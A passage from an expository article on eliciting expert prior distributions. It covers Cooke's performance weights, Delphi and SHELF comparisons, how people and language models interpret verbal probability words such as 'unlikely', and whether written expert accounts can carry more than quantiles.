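Cooke instead took 13 studies with at least 16 test questions each, used half of each study's questions to set the experts' weights and predicted the other half, then swapped the halves. Cooke's weights performed better in 20 of the 26 comparisons.

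Colson and Cooke ran a larger test on the 33 newer studies. They set the weights on 80% of the questions, scored the pools on the rest, and averaged over every possible split. Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. The typical ratio between their scores was 1.44, compared with 3.36 when the weights were set and tested on the same questions. The ratio ranged from 0.44 in a study of surgical procedures to about 7.5 in one of flight crew errors.

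The components of the score, calibration and informativeness, matter more than the number of wins. On new questions, Cooke's weights produced distributions about twice as informative as equal weights did, but their calibration score was only about 75% as high. They score higher on the product of the two because their distributions are narrower. Colson and Cooke consider the loss of calibration small compared with the huge differences between experts. But an analyst who fears an overconfident prior more than a vague one has a reason to use equal weights, which also require no test questions.

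Other measures give Cooke's weights some support. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) scores combined distributions by the logarithm of the density they gave to the true value. It reports that a new Bayesian method of combining experts beat single experts, equal weights and Cooke's weights in most of the 45 older studies, with the smallest advantage over Cooke's weights. But all these tests use some test questions to predict others, so, as O'Hagan notes, they don't show that the weights work for the quantities the panel was convened to judge.

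Clemen also asked whether the weights reward honest answers to each question. Cooke's guarantee is that, in the long run, an expert maximises her expected score over the whole set of answers only by stating her true beliefs. Cooke defends scoring the whole set with an example of two rain forecasters who each spread 1,000 forecasts evenly from 5% to 95%. For the first, it rains exactly as often as forecast. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. A common score that marks each forecast separately gives the first 0.665 and the second 0.835, which Cooke takes to show that scoring answers one by one can reward bad calibration. But anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would prefer the second forecaster, whom the calibration score ranks lower.

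A newer criticism is that the test questions often cover the same kind of quantity in several regions or years, so one unexpected event can push all the true values the same way. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) simulated well-calibrated experts who answered such questions. A test that should reject 5% of them rejected up to 68%. In three real studies, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, the whole set never carries more information than about 15 independent questions.

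### Delphi, IDEA and a direct comparison

Delphi is a compromise between discussion and averaging. The experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again, for two or more rounds. The analyst then pools the final distributions, often with equal weights. The procedure keeps strong personalities from dominating but limits how much the experts can learn from each other. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) has two rounds with a facilitated discussion between them, and the analyst can add test questions and weights.

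Nobody knows which protocol is most accurate. A proper experiment would randomly assign many real experts to different protocols and have them estimate many quantities whose true values later become known. The closest so far is the motor neurone disease study, in which Williams and colleagues had the same three specialists answer ten test questions alone and then as a SHELF group. The researchers calculated Cooke's weights for each question from the other nine.

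| | Squared error of the median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best single expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Cooke's weights | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

SHELF did best on the two scores based on the whole distribution, and Cooke's weights gave the most accurate medians. With three experts and ten questions, the small gaps between methods could easily be chance. The comparison also favours SHELF in one respect, because the group's members had already thought about every question individually. It left out one question at a time, which Cooke considers biased against his weights. The clearest result is that combining the experts in any of these ways gave better distributions than the best single expert's, although equal weights did slightly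 worse on the medians.

### People and days

O'Hagan's meeting on long-term illness lasted one day and produced three distributions. Training, a practice exercise and a review of the evidence filled the morning, and work on the over-85s didn't start until 14:15. With five experts and a facilitator, the meeting took six person-days, or two per distribution, not counting time spent on recruitment and the dossier.

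Cooke's method doesn't require the experts to meet, but they have to answer more questions. The panels in Colson and Cooke's studies had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions. With ten test questions and three quantities of interest, each expert has to state 39 quantiles. Test questions are hard to find because they must come from the experts' own field and have answers that the experts don't know. In *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane call the method "fairly demanding".

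Saving time can leave experts poorly prepared. The first time the European Food Safety Authority used Delphi for probabilities, it emailed detailed instructions, and the answers showed that experts had not read or not understood them. Williams and colleagues let their specialists do the individual stage online, then found at the meeting that they were unsure what some of the parameters meant. In Morgan and colleagues' review of clinical trials, only 22 of 41 publications reported training the experts.

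A better way to save time is to use the full elicitation procedure for fewer quantities. The food authority's guidance suggests starting with a best estimate and a rough margin for each quantity. The analyst then runs the model with each quantity at both ends of its margin and uses the full procedure only for those that change the result.

The polyarteritis meeting took 30 days of specialists' time, and its prior for the standard drug held about as much information as data from five patients. For a common disease, recruiting five more patients would take far less effort, but the polyarteritis trial enrolled only 11 children.

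## How much do words such as "likely" tell a listener?

The methods described so far all produce numbers, and they take hours of experts' time. The physician might prefer to say, "The response rate is unlikely to exceed 0.40." Psychologists call a word or phrase such as "unlikely" a verbal probability. It is the narrowest kind of statement an expert can make in words, because it replaces just one number. If a listener could recover that number from the word, the sentence would be as useful as an answer in the fixed-interval method, and it would take the physician five seconds.

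People typically prefer to hear probabilities as numbers but to state their own in words. Erev and Cohen (1990), in *Verbal versus numerical probabilities*, called this the preference paradox. Words are easier to produce, some speakers doubt that their audience can understand numbers, and a vague forecast is harder to prove wrong. A better reason is that an exact figure can suggest more precision than the speaker has. Fleiner and Vennekens, in *Methods to Effectively Communicate Verbal Probability Expressions in Human-AI Teams*, consider experts' preference for words a main reason that eliciting probabilities is hard.

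### How widely the meanings vary

*A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes an experiment in which 20 people put 11 probabilities into words. Each probability appeared as a coloured sector on a wheel, so people could differ only in their wording. Together they used 111 different phrases. In about half the cases, the use of a phrase varied more within one person than between people.

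In another experiment, people gave the lowest and highest probabilities that each phrase could stand for. The typical range was about 10 percentage points for "almost certain" and over 50 for "possible". So even a listener who knows exactly how the physician uses "possible" learns little from it.

Researchers can describe such a range in more detail with a membership function, a curve that shows how well each probability fits a phrase. They show a person two wheels and ask which one fits "unlikely" better, and by how much. Each person's curve is fairly stable and predicts her choices in other tasks, such as how much she bids for a lottery described in words. A membership function shows that 20% is a good example of "unlikely" and 35% a poor one, but it isn't a probability distribution, because it doesn't show how often the physician has 20% in mind when she uses the word.

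Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, measured how much listeners disagree about what such words mean. They showed 94 people sentences in which a named person calls something likely or unlikely, such as one where Catherine thinks it "somewhat likely" that a defendant will be convicted. Participants stated the probability they thought the person had in mind, in steps of five percentage points. Across 14 phrases, two randomly chosen answers to the same phrase matched only about 18% of the time. A typical person's reading of a phrase was 9 points from the group's average.

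According to the review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people also take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event is common than when it is rare. When two events are equally common, they read the phrase as a higher probability for the one with worse consequences. If liver failure and headaches were equally common, a patient might therefore read "a small chance of liver failure" as more probable than "a small chance of a headache". The topic of the advice seems to matter less. Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases*, found that people gave 23 phrases much the same meanings in medical advice as in investment advice.

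Words also convey things other than probability. In an experiment reported in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019), verbal probabilities conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than the probability itself, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly than a recommendation. The physician could describe the same 20% as "some chance" or as "doubtful", but only "some chance" sounds like a reason to try the drug.

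People also call the most typical value of a quantity "likely" even when its probability is low, as Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022) report in *What is a "likely" amount?* Suppose the physician says that a response rate between 0.25 and 0.35 is "likely". If her belief is Beta(6,14), that range has a probability of only 37%, but she calls it likely because it surrounds her best guess. An analyst who takes "likely" to mean at least 66% would need a prior equivalent to data from about 75 patients, instead of 20, to give the range that probability.

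### Translation tables

Some organisations deal with the variation by publishing a translation table that assigns each term a range of probabilities. Fleiner and Vennekens reproduce the one that the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) uses. Eight of its nine terms form opposite pairs:

| Low term | Probability | High term | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlikely | 10–33% | Likely | 66–90% |
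| Very unlikely | 5–10% | Very likely | 90–95% |
| Extremely unlikely | 1–5% | Extremely likely | 95–99% |
| Almost impossible | 0–1% | Almost certain | 99–100% |

The ninth term, "about as likely as not", covers 33% to 66%. An expert can also answer "more likely than not", meaning anything above 50%, or report that she can't give a probability.

The ranges at the ends of the table are more extreme than ordinary usage. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined several older surveys to get the average meaning of 115 phrases. "Unlikely" averaged about 20%, well within EFSA's range, and "likely" averaged 66%, at the bottom of its range. But "very likely" averaged 85% and "almost certain" 92%, both below their ranges in the table. An expert who uses "almost certain" without having looked at the table probably means well under 99%.

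Even if the physician and the analyst both follow the table, a single word leaves the prior very uncertain. Suppose she gives a mean of 0.30 and says that the rate is unlikely to exceed 0.40. A beta distribution with a known mean needs only one more number, so the analyst can calculate the prior's weight for any probability she might have meant by "unlikely".

| Probability of a rate above 0.40 | Weight of the prior | Posterior mean after 12 responses in 20 |
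| --- | --- | --- |
| 10%, the bottom of EFSA's range | 36 patients | 0.41 |
| 16%, as in Beta(6,14) | 20 patients | 0.45 |
| 20%, the average meaning in surveys | 14 patients | 0.48 |
| 31%, near the top of EFSA's range | 3 patients | 0.56 |

(No beta distribution with a mean of 0.30 gives a probability as high as 33%, so the table stops at 31%.) Her opinion counts for nearly twice as much as the trial at one end of the range and hardly at all at the other. The word rules out some priors, such as Beta(60,140), which puts well under 1% of its probability above 0.40. But it doesn't tell us how her knowledge compares with data from 20 patients, which matters most for the result.

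The largest test of whether readers follow a translation table used the one from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. That table defines "unlikely" as below 33%, for example, and "very likely" as above 90%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a 2014 study by Budescu and three colleagues, which covered nearly 11,000 people in 25 samples and 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability that each was meant to convey. One group saw the sentences as printed and could consult the translation table. The other group saw the range next to each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The accompanying table shows how many estimates fell within the IPCC's range.

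| Term | Word alone, with the table available | Word with its range beside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |

In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the range beside the word helped with all four terms, but most estimates still fell outside the printed range. Some of those readers may have been giving their own opinion of the climate claim instead of the probability stated in the sentence.

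Another option is to change the ranges to match how people use the words. Budescu and colleagues based new ranges on the American participants' everyday meanings and checked them against the British and Australian answers. About 40% of the answers were consistent with the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. But a table fitted to one country's usage may not suit another's. In *Lost in translation?*, British readers' interpretations differed somewhat from the IPCC's definitions, while Chinese readers' differed much more and varied more from person to person.

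Verma, Howgego and Padma quote N. H. Ravindranath, who helped to draft one of the IPCC's summaries, as saying that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and that none "raised any serious objection". But people who misread a word don't usually know it, so they have no reason to object. Budescu calls this an "illusion of communication".

These readers were members of the public. An elicitation has an advantage over a printed report because the facilitator can show the expert the table before she speaks. The expert then picks one of nine ranges, which amounts to answering a fixed-interval question with coarse answers. Fleiner and Vennekens note that people don't use translation tables effectively to look up meanings, and they recommend always giving the numbers along with the word. They also consider the lack of empirical testing a major concern.

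### Do words make the judgment itself less accurate?

Even if the listener understands her words, the physician may judge less well when she thinks in words than in numbers. Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick (1993), in *Comparing the Calibration and Coherence of Numerical and Verbal Probability Judgments*, tested this by removing most of the misunderstanding. Each participant chose a small personal vocabulary and placed it on a numerical scale, so the researchers knew what each word meant to that person. They could then score verbal judgments in the same way as numerical ones.

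Accuracy scores were virtually identical in the two formats. In both, the probabilities that people gave to an event and to its opposite added up to about 100%, as consistency requires. But people chose the middle category more often when they answered in numbers, and they were more overconfident when they answered in words. The greater overconfidence suggests that using words would not help with the overly narrow intervals that people give when asked for numbers.

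Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded more than 800,000 numerical forecasts of political events to the coarse categories that common verbal expressions imply, including those recommended to intelligence analysts. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, so the forecasters' finer distinctions contained useful information.

The two results are compatible. Wallsten and colleagues gave each person a vocabulary whose meanings had been measured for that person, while Friedman and colleagues imposed the same categories on everyone. Words therefore seem to lose little accuracy if somebody has measured what they mean to the speaker, and more if the listener relies on a general table. Measuring them takes work, though, and the expert has to provide numbers.

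The usual quadratic score can measure the effect of rounding an expert's probability. It penalizes a forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). If a well-calibrated expert believes p and the analyst records q, the expected penalty rises by (p − q)². EFSA's "unlikely" covers 10% to 33%. If all beliefs in that range are equally common and the analyst replaces each with the midpoint, 21.5%, the average penalty rises from 0.164 to about 0.169, or about 3%.

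So a forecaster of single events loses little, at least in this part of the scale. The error matters more for a prior because the analyst uses the probability to work out how sure the expert is. If the physician means 10% and the analyst records 21.5%, the weight of her prior falls from 36 patients to about 12. A translation table precise enough for reporting a risk may therefore be much too coarse for setting a prior.

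### How language models read the words

A language model that converts an expert's sentences into a prior has to interpret words such as "likely". Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a survey of 123 people on 17 phrases. GPT-3.5's answers differed significantly from people's on 11 phrases, and GPT-4's on 12. GPT-4's median was the same as people's for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even", but differed by 15 points for "likely" and 10 for "unlikely".

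A difference of ten percentage points matters a lot in the drug example. If the physician means 20% by "unlikely", her prior carries as much weight as data from 14 patients. If the model assigns the word 10%, the figure is 36 patients, and if it assigns 30%, about 4.

Maloney and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about the same model. They asked 50 people, half of them in a medical context and half in an investment one, to guess the probability behind each of the 23 phrases, and gave GPT-4 the same task. In both contexts, GPT-4 disagreed with the people less than the median person disagreed with the others. Its estimate was far from the typical person's for only two phrases, "low risk" in the investment context and "not certain" in the medical one. People's estimates were also closer together, differing by about 8 points between two phrases where GPT-4's differed by 10.

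Fleiner and Vennekens suggest that the studies disagree because they used different phrases and sentences. The studies also tested different things. Tang and colleagues tested whether the model's answers had the same distribution as people's, so a model whose answers were consistently ten points too high or too low would fail. Maloney and colleagues tested whether the model was a worse listener than a person. People disagree so much that a listener can be ten points off on some phrases and still be better than most people.

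Belem and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They gave ten models the same sentences about what Catherine and others believe. Seven matched the human answers better than an individual did on average. GPT-4's average interpretation of a phrase was 4.6 points from the human average, compared with 8.9 for a typical person. Two small models were off by about 20 points. The models' answers also varied less than people's. A good model's interpretation of "unlikely" is therefore close to the average person's, which helps only if the physician uses the word in the average way.

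The sentences in that test were ones a model couldn't check, such as whether somebody's boss has two pets. Belem and colleagues then used easy trivia, half of it true and half false. Whether a statement is true shouldn't affect a reading of what the speaker believes, but the six models that had matched people best gave readings 7 points lower, on average, when the statement was false. For the word "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference. In a repeat with 400 other statements, nine of the ten models showed a gap, ranging from 6 to 17 points.

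This is a serious flaw for elicitation, because the physician is consulted for knowledge that the model may lack. If she says that a response rate above 0.40 is possible and the model's training data suggest that drugs of this kind fail, the model may record a lower probability than she meant. The prior would then reflect the training data as well as her opinion, and neither she nor the analyst could tell from the number alone. The effect should be weaker for a new drug than for trivia, since the training data contain less evidence about the answer, but Belem and colleagues didn't test such cases.

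All three studies tested models from 2024 or earlier. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 phrases without a surrounding sentence. They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. On average, the models put the phrases in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the phrases in between, the models generally gave higher probabilities than people do. The largest gap was for "possible", with an average of about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

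People's average readings of "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, although the words look like opposites. The models' readings add up to about 96%, so on average they are about 5 points higher per word than people's. If a model assigns 25% to a word the physician uses to mean 20%, the weight of her prior drops from 14 patients to about 8. Petridis and colleagues also found weak evidence that the shift is larger for negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable" than for positive ones.

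Asking models to explain their answers usually made each model's answers more consistent, but it didn't remove the upward shift, and it moved the models further apart. It also sometimes led GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, to give "impossible" a probability of 50% or 90%. It sometimes led another small model, gpt-oss-20b, to estimate how likely somebody was to type the question instead of the probability meant by "almost certain".

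Petridis and colleagues also measured how much information remains after a model converts a number to a word and back. They gave each model a number from 0 to 100, asked it for a word, and then, in a separate query, asked what number the word stood for. Always answering 50 would produce an average error of 25 points.

| Model | Average error after the round trip |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 points |
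| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 points |
| GPT-4o | 7.1 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 points |

The larger models lose only a few points when they decode their own words. Decoding the physician's words is harder, because she may use them differently. The mismatch also matters when a program describes the fitted prior to her so that she can correct it. Models use "unlikely" for higher probabilities than people do, so she would tend to underestimate the probability that the program meant. Showing her the percentage avoids this problem.

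Fleiner and Vennekens propose letting the expert and the program learn each other's usage. They start with a standard table and talk only in words, and the expert adds terms where she needs finer distinctions. As the program gathers evidence about what her words correspond to, it starts answering in numbers while she continues to use words. Finally, both use numbers. Fleiner and Vennekens have outlined this process but not tested it with experts. For the physician's single sentence, it would be quicker for the program to ask her what percentage she means by "unlikely".

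## Why might an expert's written account carry more than quantiles?

A single word such as "unlikely" is a poor substitute for one number, but a paragraph can contain information that quantile questions don't elicit. The argument for letting experts write rests on four claims. Few analysts use numerical elicitation, although the methods are decades old. Much of what experts know concerns the shape of a relationship and its limits, exceptions and causes, which quantiles express poorly. Language models can now convert a paragraph into a form that a statistical model can use, a job that used to need a statistician. The fourth claim, that writing a paragraph takes less training than stating quartiles, is the weakest.

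### Why so few analysts elicit priors

Mikkola and colleagues give technical, practical and societal reasons why prior elicitation isn't used more widely, and consider them about equally important. The technical reason is that nobody knows how to design an elicitation method that is accurate and fast for any model an analyst might build. The practical reason is that elicitation tools aren't built into the software people use for modeling. Somebody who writes a model in Stan, a popular language for Bayesian models, can't open an elicitation window for its priors. The societal reason is that elicitation has no famous successes, so funders see little reason to pay for better tools, and without better tools a famous success is unlikely. Mikkola and colleagues know of no systematic study of the question. They admit that some of these claims lack direct scientific evidence and rely partly on their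 contact with users of Stan and similar software.

EFSA warns in its *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* that formal elicitation methods require significant time and resources. The UK government gives its analysts the same warning, according to *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (2025).

Written accounts would remove some of these obstacles. The physician's paragraph about a drug doesn't depend on the model, so the analyst can replace a logistic regression with something else without another session with her. She also needs no special software. But testing a text method properly requires real experts and realistic tasks, just as testing any other method does. And an analyst who emails a request for a paragraph instead of holding a meeting may get no reply, since Morgan and colleagues report that elicitation by post, email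 or online form often has low response and engagement rates.

### One sentence against thirty numbers

Suppose the physician says of a drug, "The effect rises with dose, levels off near 50 mg and is absent in patients without the enzyme." To get the same knowledge in numbers, an analyst could ask for quartiles of the effect, measured as the percentage-point increase in response rate, at ten doses from 10 mg to 100 mg. The physician might give quartiles of 15, 18 and 21 at every dose from 50 mg up.

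The analyst now has thirty numbers, but none of them links one dose to another. If the analyst treats the ten beliefs as independent, the effects at 60 mg and 70 mg will typically differ by about 4 points in a draw from the prior, although the physician believes they are practically equal. The error grows when data arrive. If a trial at 60 mg finds an effect of 12 points and carries as much information as her prior, her estimate for 60 mg falls from 18 to 15. Her estimate for 100 mg should also fall to 15, because she thinks the curve is flat between those doses, but the independent priors leave it at 18.

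The thirty numbers also leave out the enzyme. If the drug has no effect in the 10% of patients who lack it and adds 20 points in everyone else, the average effect is 18, the median she gave. In a region where 30% of patients lack the enzyme, the average would be 14, and the quartiles give the analyst no reason to expect that.

To capture the links in numbers, the analyst would need a correlation for each of the 45 pairs of doses, and experts judge correlations poorly. A commenter on a blog post by Aki Vehtari, one of Mikkola's co-authors, recalls hearing Kadane say in about 1982 that it was difficult to get consistent sets of correlations from people. The commenter concluded that analysts should estimate correlations from data instead.

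The sentence has gaps of its own:

| What the analyst needs | Quartiles at ten doses | The sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The size of the effect | Yes | No |
| How sure the physician is of it | Yes | No |
| That a surprise at 60 mg should change the estimate for 100 mg | No | Yes |
| That some patients get no benefit | No | Yes |
| How many patients that is | No | No |

The two work best together. The sentence suggests a curve for patients who have the enzyme, with d for the dose, E for the height of the plateau and D for the dose where it begins:

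$$\text{effect}(d) = E \times \min\left(\frac{d}{D},\, 1\right)$$

The effect is zero for patients without the enzyme. The physician then gives quartiles for E, for D and for the share of patients who lack the enzyme. These nine numbers replace thirty and capture more of what she knows. The formula also adds an assumption she didn't state, that the effect rises in a straight line up to the plateau.

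A defender of numerical methods can fairly object that a competent facilitator wouldn't ask for ten separate sets of quartiles, but would hear the same sentence in conversation and build the same curve. Facilitators at GSK already ask whether a drug works at all before they ask how well it works. Experts can also draw a shape. For *Expert Elicitation for Latent Growth Curve Models*, 14 psychologists and nurses from the three Dutch burn centres used a graphical tool to specify how posttraumatic stress symptoms develop in individual children with burns. The software then displayed the average course and its uncertainty for the expert to approve.

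Numerical elicitation can capture shapes and exceptions, but only if someone thinks to ask about them. A facilitator who has never heard of the enzyme won't ask about it, but a physician who writes freely may bring it up. According to the review *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026), the main advantage of qualitative methods is that they bring out implicit knowledge, differing interpretations and local circumstances that probabilities capture only to a limited extent. Under EFSA's guidance, assessors already record the experts' reasons beside their probabilities, but the model uses only the probabilities.

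Some statements about a curve's shape add no accuracy. *Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves* (2026) tests shape constraints on simulated curves that rise and level off. Telling the model only that the curve never falls did not improve accuracy, but adding a penalty that favours a smooth approach to the plateau did. A standard flexible model that lacked both had an error 1.26 times as large. This suggests that "levels off near 50 mg" is the more useful half of the physician's claim, and that "rises with dose" adds little on its own.

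### Telling compared with showing

Psychologists have tested whether language conveys rules better than examples do. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) paired teachers with learners in an online game, where the learner collected objects that each earned or lost a point. Only the teacher could see the values. Between rounds, some teachers typed messages and others replayed the round while the learner watched. After ten rounds, the learner stated the value of all eight kinds of object. The simplest rules for these values depended on one feature, such as colour, and the most complex on all three (colour, shape and filling).

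In the first experiment, with 227 pairs, messages worked better than replays, and the gap widened with the complexity of the rule. Their regression implies that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with messages as with replays for the simplest rule, and about 3.6 times as high for the most complex. Learners who had watched replays tended, though only weakly, to settle on a simpler rule than the true one. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) reports a similar pattern among simulated agents, with demonstrations working better on easy tasks and language doing relatively better as the tasks got harder.

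Quartiles at ten doses are like a replay because they are examples of what the rule implies, and the analyst has to guess the rule. In a second experiment by Sumers and colleagues, the teachers who gave replays found their job easy while their learners found it hard, so the work of inference had shifted from teacher to learner. In numerical elicitation, that work shifts to the analyst, who knows less about the drug than the physician does.

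The second experiment, with 298 pairs, also shows when language works less well. Some teachers could see which objects were valuable but not their colour, shape or filling. They had to write messages like "top left the top 2 are negative", and their learners did much worse. Replays worked about as well as before. Language had worked when teachers could see these features because both players had words for them.

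The physician has such a word for the enzyme. Other fields may lack the words, and Sumers and colleagues note that people still teach music, sport and medical procedures largely by demonstration. The teachers in their game also knew the rule for certain, unlike an expert in an elicitation. The experiments support the claim that words convey shapes and exceptions well, but they don't test whether words can convey an expert's uncertainty, which quantiles were designed to capture.

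### Is writing easier than stating quartiles?

Most people can't express what they know as probabilities, according to Mikkola and colleagues. They will give probabilities if asked, but perhaps after only superficial thought. Experts can write a paragraph without learning about quartiles, a term that some of GSK's experts didn't fully understand even after training.

Writing a good paragraph is still hard. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) asked each of 388 people about their preferences on one of three topics: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some wrote a short paragraph, while others spent five minutes labelling examples or answering questions GPT-4 wrote as it went along. GPT-4 then predicted how each person would judge new cases.

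Answering GPT-4's questions generally led to better predictions than writing unaided. Its yes-or-no questions did better than the written paragraphs in all three areas, although the sample was too small to be sure about the bread case. Across all the kinds of question, the interactive methods did better than writing in 6 of 10 comparisons of the final predictions, and in 7 of 10 when speed also counted. Participants generally found these methods less mentally demanding than writing, especially labelling examples and answering yes-or-no questions.

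For email addresses, predictions based on the paragraphs were slightly worse than predictions made with no information about the person. The difference may be noise, but some participants had misstated their own rules. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one that ended in ".edu". These participants were describing their own preferences, which nobody knows better than they do. A physician who writes that the effect "is absent" without the enzyme may likewise have forgotten an exception that she would recognise if somebody described it.

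Writers also leave things out. In a similar game, reported in *Show or Tell?* (2020), many teachers who could type messages named the most valuable objects immediately but mentioned the worthless ones later or never. With a questionnaire, they would have had to answer a question about the worthless objects too.

People may not write much, either. *ProCompNav* (2026) concerns a robot that asks a person which of several similar objects to find. All 20 people who tried it preferred yes-or-no questions to open ones, and their median response time was 2.7 seconds for yes-or-no questions and 9.3 seconds for open ones. About 89% of the open answers (in Korean) had three words or fewer. An expert writing about her own subject would surely write more than these participants did, but an analyst can't count on getting a full page.

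The obvious remedy is for the program to ask follow-up questions. In *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (2024), users answered three questions about a document they wanted, then compared a version written with their answers to one written without them. The questions helped. The program might ask the physician whether the effect is zero without the enzyme, or whether it falls again at very high doses. If it asked whether the plateau is more likely to be above 20 points than below, it would be asking about the median. A well-run written elicitation therefore includes some of the same questions as SHELF, but only after the expert has decided what matters.

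No published study seems to have asked the same experts for both quantiles and free text about the same quantities. The closest is *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, for which Grigore and three colleagues invited 27 clinical experts to judge the same quantities by two methods, both numerical. A proper test would compare the priors from quantiles and from text on quantities whose true values later become known. For now, the claim that text carries more than quantiles rests on examples like the dose sentence and on experiments with games and preferences.

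### Ambiguous words and knowledge without words

"Near 50 mg" could mean 45 to 55 or 30 to 70, and a reader can't tell which. As with "likely", the solution is to ask for the number. Ambiguity about structure does more damage. Li and colleagues give the example of someone who enjoys reading about tennis, and who might follow the professional circuit or want to improve her own serve. "The effect levels off" could mean that every patient's response stops growing near 50 mg, or that each patient has a different threshold and nearly all of them have passed it by then. Both readings predict the same average curve but different results for a patient who gets 30 mg. A careful reader would notice both meanings and ask, but if a careless reader silently picks one, the resulting prior will look just as precise.

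Experts can't put some of their knowledge into words. An experienced physician may sense that a patient will do badly without being able to say why. Quantiles have the advantage here, because she can state a median of 0.30 without explaining it. *Utilising Deep Learning to Elicit Expert Uncertainty* (2025) describes a third method, which infers the expert's distribution from the decisions she makes in her ordinary work, so she doesn't need to know statistics or explain her judgment. However, the method requires such decisions, and there are none for a new drug.

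### Can anyone check a written account?

Cooke's test works because an analyst can count how many true values fall between an expert's stated quantiles. The analyst can't do this with a paragraph, but can score the prior derived from it on the same test questions. That score is enough to decide whether to use the prior. If it is poor, though, the analyst doesn't know whether the expert was wrong or the reader misunderstood her, so can't tell whom to correct.

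Another approach scores the text itself. *ElicitationGPT* (2024) proposes a way to do this and applies it to reviews of student homework. A language model summarises the points in the instructor's review, which then serve as the standard for scoring what other reviewers wrote. Elicitation from experts rarely has such a standard. The analyst could check some of the physician's claims after a trial that included patients without the enzyme, but by then would no longer need her prior for that trial.

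### Beliefs that the reader adds

People have turned written findings into distributions before. The *Protocol for evaluation of the cost-effectiveness of ePrescribing systems* has experts consider qualitative findings, such as staff attitudes to new prescribing software, along with the statistics, and then state probability densities for how well the software works. Those experts are asked for their own opinions. When a language model reads the physician's account, however, the analyst wants only the physician's opinion, and the model's own prior can affect the result.

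The dose sentence, for example, gives no number for the height of the plateau, so a model that has to produce a complete prior must supply one, most likely from its training data. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) openly acknowledges the same problem. The researchers wrote short hints about each subject and had language models turn them into priors for the coefficients of a predictive model. The hints supplied part of the direction of each effect, and the language models supplied the sizes, the variances and the links between coefficients.

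The variances are the worst thing to leave to the reader because they set the prior's weight. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports that the intervals language models give are systematically too narrow. A physician who left the variances out of a careful, modest paragraph could therefore end up with an overconfident prior. Models can also distort what she did write, as they did with "possible" in Belem and colleagues' trivia test.

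One reply is to limit what the language model does. *HapBO* (Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato, 2026) presents a system that uses prior knowledge to find the best settings for an experiment in few attempts. The language model may only translate the expert's sentences into a fixed vocabulary of shapes, interactions and regions to avoid. An ordinary program then calculates the prior by set rules. Each belief is tagged with its source, and the program gives more weight to the expert's beliefs than to the model's. But the model chooses how much weight each belief gets and states its overall confidence, so its own beliefs can still influence the prior.

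The analyst can also measure what the model itself added by having it write one prior without the expert's text and one with it, then comparing the two. Giroux and colleagues did something like this with recordings from 40 muscle sites in rats, where the task was to find the spot on the brain's motor cortex whose stimulation moved the muscle most. Searching with the model's own prior did no better than searching without a prior. With one informative sentence from an expert, the search needed less than half as many attempts to match the final result of the search without a prior, so the useful knowledge came from the expert. Nearly identical priors would have meant that the expert's text added little or that the model made little use of it.

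### Judging statements instead of writing them

An expert who leaves things out of her own account might still recognise them in somebody else's. Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems act as people intend, proposed a method that uses people's judgment in this way. In *Learning the prior* (2020), he worries that a neural network trained on past cases has a strange implicit prior that depends on technical details of the training. Two networks can fit the past cases equally well but make different predictions about new kinds of case, and neither set of predictions need match what a sensible person would expect.

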